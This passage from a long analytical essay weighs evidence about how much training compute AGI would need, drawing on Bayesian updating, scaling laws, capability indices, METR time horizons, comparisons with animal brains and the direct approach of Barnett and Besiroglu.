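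The estimate also depends on the starting point. Davidson usually counts from the compute that $1 would buy in 1956, so nearly 18 orders of magnitude had passed without AGI by the time of GPT-3. With his central assumptions, that puts the chance of AGI in the next order of magnitude at about 1/42. Starting from 10^21 FLOP, as his evolution anchor does, leaves most of those failures out of the count. The later start seems more reasonable for compute, since $1 bought fewer than a million operations in 1956 and nobody would have expected AGI from that.

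### How thoroughly researchers searched each scale

All of these calculations treat a scale as ruled out once a single run has passed it. Davidson counts only record-breaking runs as compute trials. A hundred laboratories could each train a completely different system at 10^23 FLOP without adding a trial if somebody had already used slightly more, but one run that repeated an old design with 20% more compute than the record would add one. Davidson would have preferred to use the total compute used in AI research, but chose the largest run because it is easier to measure and forecast.

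Researchers have tried very few methods at the largest scales. Among the runs near 10^23 FLOP by 2020, AlphaStar learned to play *StarCraft* and GPT-3 learned to predict text. AlphaStar's failure to become AGI is almost no evidence about the requirement, since a program that has only experienced *StarCraft* would not be AGI even with a million times the compute. Cotra's definition of the requirement also allows researchers two to five years to work out a suitable design, whereas GPT-3 was a first attempt at its size.

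GPT-3 was not the best model possible with its training compute, since gpt-oss-20b later did much better with about the same amount. Part of that improvement came from methods and data that did not exist in 2020, so it should count as algorithmic progress. Researchers might have achieved some of the rest in 2020 without new ideas, but nobody can say how much.

One reply to this is that researchers try many methods with little compute and scale up only the best, so a single run at 10^23 FLOP may reflect hundreds of earlier experiments. This works well for methods that are already better at small scale, but poorly for those whose advantage appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as compute increased. A method that needs 10^22 FLOP to outperform the alternatives could easily do worse in every small comparison.

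Early failures are also weaker evidence if AGI requires several separate achievements, because success is then almost impossible until most of them are in place. Davidson tested this with a model in which AGI needs multiple independent breakthroughs. The chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He gave this model the same probability of AGI within the first 100 years as his original model, which used a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with 100. These increases depend on not knowing how many breakthroughs are left. If we knew several were still missing, the chance would fall.

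We can build incomplete search into the formula for failure. Let d be the probability that AGI would have appeared by now if the requirement were below c. Failure was then possible even with a low requirement, and the two parts of the distribution change as follows:

ranges above c: probability before ÷ (1 − d × F(c))

ranges below c: probability before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d × F(c))

When d is 100%, this is the original result. For the log-uniform prior from 10^17 to 10^41 and runs up to Grok 4's size, it gives:

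| Chance that researchers would have found AGI (d) | Probability of 10^38 to 10^41 | Probability that the requirement is below 10^26.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 0% |
| 50% | 16% | 25% |
| 20% | 14% | 35% |

The less thorough the search has been, the less the absence of AGI so far raises the probability of very large compute requirements. With d at 20%, the probability that AGI requires 10^38 to 10^41 FLOP barely rises from its original 12.5%. Using a single value of d is a simplification, because researchers have explored 10^18 FLOP much more thoroughly than 10^26, but letting d vary with compute would have the same effect near the frontier.

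Developers have not tried every possible method, so they may also have used enough compute for AGI already. Grok 4's training took 500 times the compute that Cotra attributes to a human brain over its first 32 years. The comparison is loose, since a brain starts with whatever evolution built into it. But if the largest runs already exceed the requirement, developers lack the right method, and a larger run with the wrong one might not lead them to it.

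## What the abilities gained through scaling imply

AI systems have become far more capable, and many people take this as evidence against a requirement near 10^40 FLOP. Their argument has two premises:

1. Abilities rose steadily as training compute grew.
2. Such a rise was more probable if AGI is close to today's training runs than if it is 13 or more orders of magnitude away.

If both are true, Bayes' rule moves probability from very large requirements to smaller ones.

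The rise in abilities is easy to document, although larger training runs explain only part of it. The argument also depends on the claim that this progress shows how far away AGI is, which is much harder to defend. A driver heading east from Lisbon passes towns at about the same rate whether the destination is Madrid or Beijing, so passing towns is no evidence about which it is. The argument therefore requires a reason to think that progress in AI, unlike the driver's, is evidence of the distance left.

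### What systems can do now

Single benchmarks track progress poorly because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The trend for models without this ability was 6 points a year.

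The results are less impressive on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI that matches most experts on most intellectual work done at a computer. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, then wrote six games that worked the first time. He still found important areas where it falls well behind people.

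None of this shows how far models are from AGI. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number", and no point on the scale marks AGI.

### Three readings of GPT-4

Informed people can disagree widely about how close the same system is to AGI. Cotra, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had all seen GPT-4 before the dialogue that Habryka published in 2023. In it, they estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

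Cotra wanted people to move "pretty hard" towards the view that more compute makes AI more interesting. She also thought that forecasters who looked at compute were almost the only ones who came close to predicting when AI would become interesting, and that Moravec's old forecast was looking very good.

Erdil agreed that progress favours this view over the idea that AI stays dull until somebody has a deep insight. But he expected more compute to make AI more interesting even if scaling never leads to AGI. If he is right, the progress so far was about equally likely whether AGI needs 10^30 FLOP, 10^40 FLOP or something that compute cannot supply. He was also less impressed by Moravec's forecast that machines would match the brain in about 2010. If they did so in 2037 instead, the wait since 1988 would be more than twice as long as Moravec predicted.

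Cotra and Erdil were comparing different hypotheses, and each was right about their own comparison. Someone who believes AGI requires 10^40 FLOP also thinks that compute helps, so Cotra's Bayes factor does not apply to them.

Cotra was cautious about using impressive results to judge how far away AGI was. Kokotajlo doubted that a system able to do the work of a remote engineer at OpenAI would need as much as four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4. Cotra thought four orders was about right, because since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how well abilities shown in the lab would turn into economic value. She thought products as good as those she had been picturing in 2021 arrived only in 2023. Her experience and Hong's results are both reasons to discount claims that AGI is near when those claims rely on benchmarks.

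### Steady progress or a threshold

The link would hold if ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, from nothing at some starting point to AGI at the requirement. Suppose the starting point is 10^17 FLOP, about the size of the largest run in 2010. Grok 4, at 10^26.7 FLOP, would then have covered this share of the way:

share = (26.7 − 17) ÷ (exponent of the requirement − 17)

The share is 75% (9.7 ÷ 13) for a requirement of 10^30 FLOP and 42% (9.7 ÷ 23) for 10^40. If we could see that AI was three-quarters of the way to AGI, we would have strong evidence against a requirement of 10^40 FLOP.

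We have no way to measure this share, and the predictions also depend on where we start and whether we count effective compute:

| Assumptions | Share of the way to 10^30 | Share of the way to 10^40 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 10^17, physical compute | 75% | 42% |
| Start at 10^10, physical compute | 84% | 56% |
| Start at 10^17, algorithms improve 3x a year | 92% | 52% |
| Start at 10^17, algorithms improve 6x a year | Already passed | 59% |

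In every row, the two requirements predict clearly different shares, so even a rough judgment of how far AI has come would favour one over the other. Large requirements are much harder to tell apart. With the assumptions in the top row, a requirement of 10^35 FLOP predicts a share of 54%, only 12 points more than 10^40 does, and nobody can judge AI's abilities that finely. Even if this model is right, progress mainly supports requirements just beyond today's runs, and does little to show whether a large requirement is 10^35 or 10^40.

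Alternatively, general ability may appear only near the compute requirement. Below that threshold, more compute and data would still let systems learn one skill after another. But they would lack whatever makes human intelligence general, perhaps the ability to learn something new from a few examples, which Cotra in 2023 considered weak in AI systems. Systems trained with 10^26.7 FLOP would then have the same skills whether the threshold was 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP, so progress would have a Bayes factor of 1.

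Capability scores rise smoothly with scale. Within Meta's Llama 2 family, for example, the smallest model scores 98 on the ECI and the largest, with ten times as many parameters, scores 114. This seems to be only weak evidence for the linear model, because people build benchmarks from tasks that current models can partly do, and scores on such tasks would probably rise smoothly below a threshold too.

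Uneven abilities are more of a problem for the linear model. Erdil had seen reports that GPT-4 could hardly play tic-tac-toe, though it could do much harder things. This is more surprising if ability is a single quantity that is most of the way to AGI than if models learn skills separately. But failures this basic seem to have become rarer. Mollick still finds the latest models uneven, though he says the unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors.

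### Allowing for doubt about the link

We can include both possibilities in the calculation. Suppose that if the link holds, recent progress had a 60% chance of happening with a requirement near 10^30 FLOP and a 20% chance with one near 10^40. If there is no link, it had a 40% chance in both cases. These numbers are invented, but they show how doubt about the link affects the result:

| | Chance of the progress if AGI needs 10^30 | Chance if AGI needs 10^40 | Bayes factor |
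|---|---|---|---|
| The link holds | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| There is no link | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Even chance of each | 50% | 30% | 1.67 |

The bottom row averages the probabilities before dividing them, because averaging the two Bayes factors would give the wrong answer, 2. A forecaster who starts with equal odds on 10^30 and 10^40 would end with 25% on 10^40 if they were certain of the link, but 37.5% if they gave the link a 50% chance. The Bayes factor is 2.3 at 80% confidence in the link and 1.2 at 20%.

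Even a factor of 1.67 in favor of lower requirements can cancel most of the effect of AGI's absence so far. With the log-uniform prior from 10^17 to 10^41 FLOP, the failure of training runs up to Grok 4's size to produce AGI raised the probability of a requirement between 10^38 and 10^41 FLOP from 12.5% to 21%. If the progress from scaling was 1.67 times as probable under every lower requirement, that probability falls back to 14%. If it was three times as probable, the probability falls to 8%, below the initial 12.5%.

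Multiplying in another factor for each new benchmark record would be a mistake. Three observations with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of 27 if they were independent, but scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why a single index can summarise them. A record in mathematics and a record in programming are therefore mostly the same evidence.

### How much came from larger training runs

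The argument also assumes that compute caused the progress, which is largely true for the earlier GPT models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training, as the company did more or less the same thing at ever larger scales.

More recent models do not fit this pattern, as their ECI scores and training compute show:

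| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | About 3 × 10^23 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Very likely below 2.1 × 10^26 | 150 |

GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though it very likely used less training compute. The small model gpt-oss-20b scores 11 points higher than GPT-4 with about a seventieth of the compute. Its score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 128 to 139, and small models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones, whose training compute these figures leave out. Even so, the size of training runs can hardly explain a result like this.

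The Llama families again give a rough idea of how much compute contributed. Llama 2 gains 15 points from a tenfold increase in compute. Llama 3.1 gains 14 points from a 50-fold increase, or about 8 points per order of magnitude. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's compute, so at these rates the extra compute accounts for at most 8 to 15 of the 24 points between them. The lower figure may be closer, since the gains seem to shrink as models improve. Going from Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter model to its 405-billion-parameter one added only 3.5 points for almost six times the compute.

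Epoch AI's trends lead to a similar conclusion. At the older trend of 6 points a year, the best score would have risen by about 10 points from September 2024 to June 2026. Instead, it ended about 30 points above the trend's September 2024 level. Roughly two-thirds of that gain therefore exceeded the old trend, and it came in the period when developers introduced reasoning models. Better algorithms and data also contributed to the old trend, so larger training runs may explain less than the remaining third.

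Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. DeepSeek used it to turn its model V3 into R1, and released the two less than a month apart. R1 scored 140 on the ECI, compared with 133 for V3. But reasoning models also write much more before they answer, which takes more inference compute (the compute used to run a model). The gain could therefore come from better training or from longer thinking.

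In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these two causes. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it was built on. He plotted the reasoning model's benchmark scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and found that scores rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He then read off the line's score at the older model's answer length. The difference between that score and the older model's actual score is the gain from reinforcement learning alone, and the rest of the reasoning model's improvement comes from writing more.

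| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to estimate that better training and longer thinking each contributed about half. They measured the effect of training by switching off the model's reasoning. But they noted that the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one in that mode, so part of the apparent effect of training comes from longer thinking. Ord corrects for this. His own figures come from a single pair of models, and he says that public data are not enough to determine how the split changes between later generations.

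The split also understates the importance of reinforcement learning. Longer thinking produced most of the gain in Ord's sense, but without reinforcement learning the model could not have made good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long.

Developers may find it hard to keep increasing either kind of compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started from a very low level, but he expects further increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, though harder tasks often require more steps and therefore more inference.

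If the gains in ability came from better methods, they suggest that AGI needs less training compute with today's methods than with those of 2020. They would be much weaker evidence about the requirement with 2020 methods, which is what Cotra's estimates describe. Someone could accept every result in this record and still believe that AGI would have taken 10^40 FLOP with the methods of 2020.

The training requirement also depends on how long the finished system is allowed to think. Ord estimates that a developer who allows 100 times as much thinking can use one ten-thousandth of the compute for reinforcement learning. An AGI that can spend a month and a great deal of money on each question may need much less training than one that has to answer at the cost of a human worker. Definitions of the training requirement usually don't specify these limits on time and cost.

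### Comparisons with animal brains

We can also judge how far AI has come by comparing programs with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander reports that Cotra thought AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, used about as much compute to run as a honeybee's brain and was about equally impressive. He did not know what to make of the comparison. Their abilities are hard to compare because a bee flies, navigates and finds food in an unpredictable world, while AlphaStar plays one game very well.

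If the comparison is fair, it suggests that artificial networks use running compute about as efficiently as brains do. This supports Cotra's estimate that a human-level model would run at around 10^16 FLOP/s. But it is little evidence about training compute. Her training estimates for a model of that size range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long it takes for the model to get feedback, and a bee-level program that runs on a bee's worth of compute is compatible with every estimate in that range.

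Comparing AlphaStar's training with evolution gives a more striking result. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution sums the computation done by animal nervous systems over 600 million years. Bees appeared more than 100 million years ago, and by her method roughly 80% of that computation had been done by then. If AlphaStar matches a bee, its training achieved with 10^23 FLOP what took evolution nearly 10^41. But by the same arithmetic, evolving humans took only slightly more computation than evolving bees, so evolution's running total is a poor measure of how hard each level of ability is to reach. We cannot assume that training would also need 18 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution to get from bee-level to human-level ability.

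A broader model ranks animals and artificial networks together by net training compute, which is the compute used to train a network or the computation an animal's brain does while it grows up and learns. Very roughly, this is 10^17 operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^24 to 10^25 for a human. AlexNet, at 4.7 × 10^17, is near the honeybee, and GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, is between the raven and the human. If ability follows this scale, human-level AI should take about 10^25 FLOP to train, some 15 orders of magnitude less than 10^40.

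Developers have now tested that prediction. Training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, and neither was AGI. Supporters of the model can reply that compute is necessary but developers also need better algorithms to make full use of it. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument against 10^40. If AGI needs better algorithms, the scale no longer shows how much compute it would take with current ones.

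The two comparisons can also contradict each other. AlphaStar is level with a honeybee in running compute, but its training compute of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP implies that it should be cleverer than a raven. With either measure, we have to judge subjectively how a specialised program compares with an animal. Still, the comparisons make it less likely that machine learning is vastly less efficient than brains at everything, and that inefficiency is one reason people give for expecting very large requirements.

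### What continued investment adds

Companies would hardly have kept paying for larger training runs if earlier increases had achieved nothing. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls that when GPT-3 came out in May 2020, many people mocked it as a colossal waste because it was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better. Two years later, several organisations had built their own versions, and training at this scale had become necessary to compete in several areas of AI.

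Continued investment adds little evidence once we know what the models can do, because it is a sign of progress, which we can observe directly. Companies see unreleased models and private test results, so their spending may reveal something that outsiders don't know. But a company deciding whether to fund the next model needs to know whether that model will earn back its cost, and it could easily do so whether AGI is 3 or 13 orders of magnitude of compute away. If the chance of continued investment were 90% when AGI requires 10^30 FLOP and 85% when it requires 10^40, the Bayes factor would be only 1.06 in favor of the lower requirement.

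Investment also responds to events that have little to do with scaling. In 2022, Gwern expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT was only a somewhat improved version of an earlier OpenAI model with a more convenient web interface, but it became so popular that the large companies panicked and rushed to compete. Events unrelated to scaling could also have reduced spending. Gwern's list of risks included an economic downturn and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

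Some of the larger runs were not worthwhile either. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it. OpenAI still thought more compute was worth buying, but for a time it had better uses for that compute than a larger final training run.

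## Estimates of the requirement extrapolated from scaling trends

Several researchers have tried to estimate the training requirement without using biology. They measure how AI systems improve with compute and extrapolate the trend to human-level work. Their central estimates are mostly between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, well below 10^40, but the data they extrapolate from ends many orders of magnitude below those estimates.

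### From compute to loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

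loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. E, which they fitted at 1.69, is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, each run used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The team then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

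If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the formula depends only on the training compute, C. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives it as:

loss − E = 1070 ÷ C^0.154

Using 100 times as much compute therefore halves the gap between the loss and E.

Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do because it is an average over all tokens, so a small drop could come from better reasoning or from better spelling of place names. Skills can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time completes the task in 35% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 90%. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) cites an analysis by Owen, who found that average scores over many tasks are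 fairly predictable from loss. But no one has measured this relationship for most paid work, so a forecaster needs another way to decide which loss corresponds to AGI.

### From loss to indistinguishable text

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes a method that Barnett calls the direct approach. The method assumes that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as that human.

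A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token has a Bayes factor for a human writer over the model. When a person wrote the text, the average logarithm of this factor equals the model's loss minus E, provided that E is the true unpredictability of human text. For GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Liu's formula gives a gap of 0.14 per token. A judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs the logarithms to add up to ln 10, or 2.3, which takes about 17 tokens.

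That judge is perfect and knows the exact probability of every token. Real judges learn less from each token, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a "slowdown" factor. With a slowdown of 10, a judge would need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to recognise GPT-4.

They call this length the model's k-performance. For example, suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. To get a compute figure for a harder job, we choose a length of text that is long enough to contain the job's most difficult reasoning, then work backwards to the loss and the compute. These results use Liu's version of the formula:

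| Slowdown | 1,000 tokens | 4,800 tokens (a scientific paper) | 100,000 tokens (a book) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 10^37 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 10^50 FLOP |
| 10 | 10^30 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP | 10^43 FLOP |
| 50 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP | 10^39 FLOP |
| 250 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |

The table covers almost the whole range of opinion about the requirement. Because the exponent is only 0.154, a tenfold change in either the length or the slowdown changes the required compute by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

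Neither the slowdown nor the length has been measured reliably. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch AI for estimates. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and earn rewards for deciding quickly and accurately.

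Liu made a rough estimate from a 2023 online game called *Human or Not?*, whose players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or an AI. They guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. The game used several models, though, and Liu had a compute figure only for GPT-4.

### What the direct approach leaves above 10^40

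If we treat both ranges as bell curves on a logarithmic scale and put them into Liu's formula, the median compute requirement is about 10^34 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. This puts roughly 20% of the probability above 10^40 FLOP and about 9% below 10^25 FLOP, a level training runs had already reached without producing transformative AI.

Barnett and Besiroglu modelled the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. They rejected the simpler method of cutting off that 9% and rescaling the rest, because the probability would then jump from zero to a substantial value at exactly 10^25, whereas most people would also lower their probability for requirements just above the largest run. Even the simple cut-off, applied at Grok 4's compute, raises the share above 10^40 to only about 23%.

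The 23% is the probability that imitating people so well that a judge can't tell would take more than 10^40 FLOP. It isn't the probability that AGI needs that much, because competence doesn't require such good imitation. A program can play Go better than any human and still be easy to recognise as a program. Developers may also find methods that need less compute than imitation. Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound, but a soft one, because it assumes that the scaling law holds over many more orders of magnitude.

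In the Epoch AI article, Barnett gives a personal estimate that fewer than about 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would probably be enough to train a model roughly indistinguishable from a person over more than the length of a scientific paper. His distribution for transformative AI is centred near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He counts AI as transformative if, for example, world output grows by more than 30% in a year.

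If his distribution is a bell curve, 10^40 is 2.7 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability of a higher requirement is 0.4%. Restating the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms raises that probability to 1.4% if algorithms improved 3x a year between 2020 and 2023, or to 5% if they improved 10x a year.

A figure as low as 0.4% depends on the shape of the curve and on trusting the method. Cotra's distribution puts about 15% of its probability above 10^41 FLOP. If we give the whole approach a 10% chance of being wrong, and use Cotra's distribution in that case, this adds 1.5 percentage points, nearly four times the original figure.

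### Nine orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4

Liu's conclusion from the same scaling law sounds much more pessimistic. A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times the length at which a judge with a slowdown of 10 would recognise GPT-4. Producing a human-like paper would therefore take 2 × 10^9 times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the new model would cost $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concludes that the first AGI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT and will need something else, such as better data or architecture.

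This is 4 × 10^34 FLOP, just under the 10^35 that Barnett presents as encouraging. The two agree about the compute, but Barnett compares it with 10^41 FLOP for evolution, while Liu compares it with what the world can pay. Neither supports a requirement near 10^40 FLOP.

The figure of 200 years of output assumes that computing costs and algorithms stay as they were. If effective compute kept growing by 10.7x a year, the rate John Crox measured, it would cover the 9.3 orders of magnitude in about nine years from GPT-4's release. Growth that fast may not last, but a requirement many times larger than GPT-4's compute does not by itself imply a very long wait.

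A more basic objection concerns E and also applies to Barnett's calculation. At 4 × 10^34 FLOP, the predicted gap between loss and E is only 0.005, or 0.3% of E, but Hoffmann's team had to infer E from the losses of much smaller models. If transformers could never get within 0.01 of the true unpredictability of human text, perhaps because they can take in only a limited stretch of it at once, a judge with a slowdown of 10 would recognise any transformer within about 2,300 tokens, and no amount of compute would produce an indistinguishable paper.

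Liu compares the fitted value of E with other estimates of how unpredictable English is. Most of those estimates are near 0.8 bits per character, whereas the scaling law implies 0.54. Many of those estimates are only upper limits, so they don't contradict the lower figure, but none is accurate enough to confirm it to within 0.3%.

A high slowdown factor lowers the compute estimate because it assumes a judge who notices less, but that judge might also accept a paper with a broken proof. Requiring a judge who misses nothing raises the estimate for a paper to 10^41 FLOP. The right value depends on which flaws matter, and the formula averages over tokens, so it doesn't separate fatal errors from unusual word choices. It also doesn't show whether a model that imitates existing papers could make a new discovery.

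Hoffmann's law describes internet text, and scientific writing may be harder to learn. Epoch AI replies that power laws fit many kinds of data with similar exponents but different constants, and suggests correcting for this by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude. If data and parameters grew by the same factor from Chinchilla's levels, a run of 4 × 10^34 FLOP would also need about 4 × 10^17 tokens, more than 250,000 times as many as Chinchilla used. Developers would have to generate much of that data or use video and images.

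### Time horizons

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. They had models attempt the same tasks and estimated how the models' success rate fell for tasks that took people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may take much less time.

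METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so these tasks can no longer be used to measure how quickly the best models are improving.

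METR plots horizons against release dates, but estimating a compute requirement means plotting them against training compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* does this using Epoch AI's compute figures. The fitted line gives a fivefold longer horizon for each tenfold increase in training compute. A separate fit to only four GPT models gives a 3.2-fold longer horizon for the same increase.

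The fivefold line reaches 2.5 months at about 10^31 FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10^30 FLOP for one month. But if these are months of round-the-clock work, 2.5 of them contain almost a year of a person's working hours. A task of one working month, or about 167 hours, would then take 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The slope from the GPT models, starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, implies a higher figure of about 10^32 FLOP for a working month.

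All of these estimates are far below 10^40. At 10^40, the fivefold line reaches tasks that would take a person more than 300,000 years, and even the shallower slope from GPT-4 reaches tasks that would take about 900 working years. A system that could do such tasks would surely be AGI, so anyone who expects a requirement near 10^40 must expect the relationship to break down long before that point.

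It may already have done so, but in the direction of faster progress. GPT-5 very likely used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, so the fivefold line predicts a horizon of at most about 17 minutes, a twelfth of what METR measured. Reaching a 16-hour horizon from GPT-4's would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP on the same line, more than 100 times Grok 4's training compute. Better methods probably account for most of the difference.

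The newer models in the original plot had both more compute and better algorithms, so the plot cannot show how much of the fivefold gain came from each. Release date predicted horizons better than compute did. The data also lacked compute figures for several leading reasoning models. The growing use of reinforcement learning could change the slope again.

Long tasks may also differ from short ones in ways the trend can't reflect. Someone who spends months on a project learns from early mistakes, remembers why they made earlier decisions and deals with other people. A model might keep improving on self-contained 16-hour software tasks without acquiring those abilities. A 50% success rate would also be too low for many jobs, although METR found the same rate of improvement at 80%.

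We can also measure models against the range of human ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by roughly one standard deviation of ability within a human profession. For example, GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, beat it by 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test and by 0.5 on the SAT.

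In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. At the rate Redwood Research estimates, a model could cover that distance with about five orders of magnitude more effective compute, so an increase of 13 orders of magnitude would take even a model well below the median far past the best human. But exams test skills that language models are unusually good at, and Redwood Research gives its estimate very wide error bars.

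### A trillion times more compute

Instead of extending a curve, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks what researchers could build with a given amount of compute. In his thought experiment, computers suddenly become 10^12 times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have until the end of 2020 to make use of them, but their ideas are no better than they really were. A project like AlphaStar or GPT-3 then uses 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. Kokotajlo suggests five projects:

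| Project | How it would use the compute |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a brain-sized version of AlphaStar on about 30,000 games, and on predicting text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10^17 parameters, then combine many copies into organisations that divide up tasks, and breed the best ones |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world |
| Skunkworks | Search automatically through engineering designs, testing each in a detailed simulation |
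| Neuromorph | Simulate a scanned brain, fill in unknown details at random and adjust them over 100,000 generations |

Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo thinks this may be possible, partly because the designers could start with large-brained animals and remove the physical disadvantages of having a big brain.

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that some form of transformative AI would appear in this scenario. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, and the two figures are comparable because she also allows researchers a few years to find a design. If Kokotajlo is right, at most 10% of the probability is above 10^35, and less is above 10^40.

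Five independent projects with a 37% chance of success each would give a 90% chance that at least one works. Kokotajlo's projects are not fully independent, because OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both depend on neural networks continuing to improve with scale. He later suggested a 20% chance that the scaling laws fail within the next six orders of magnitude, in which case he thought both projects would probably fail.

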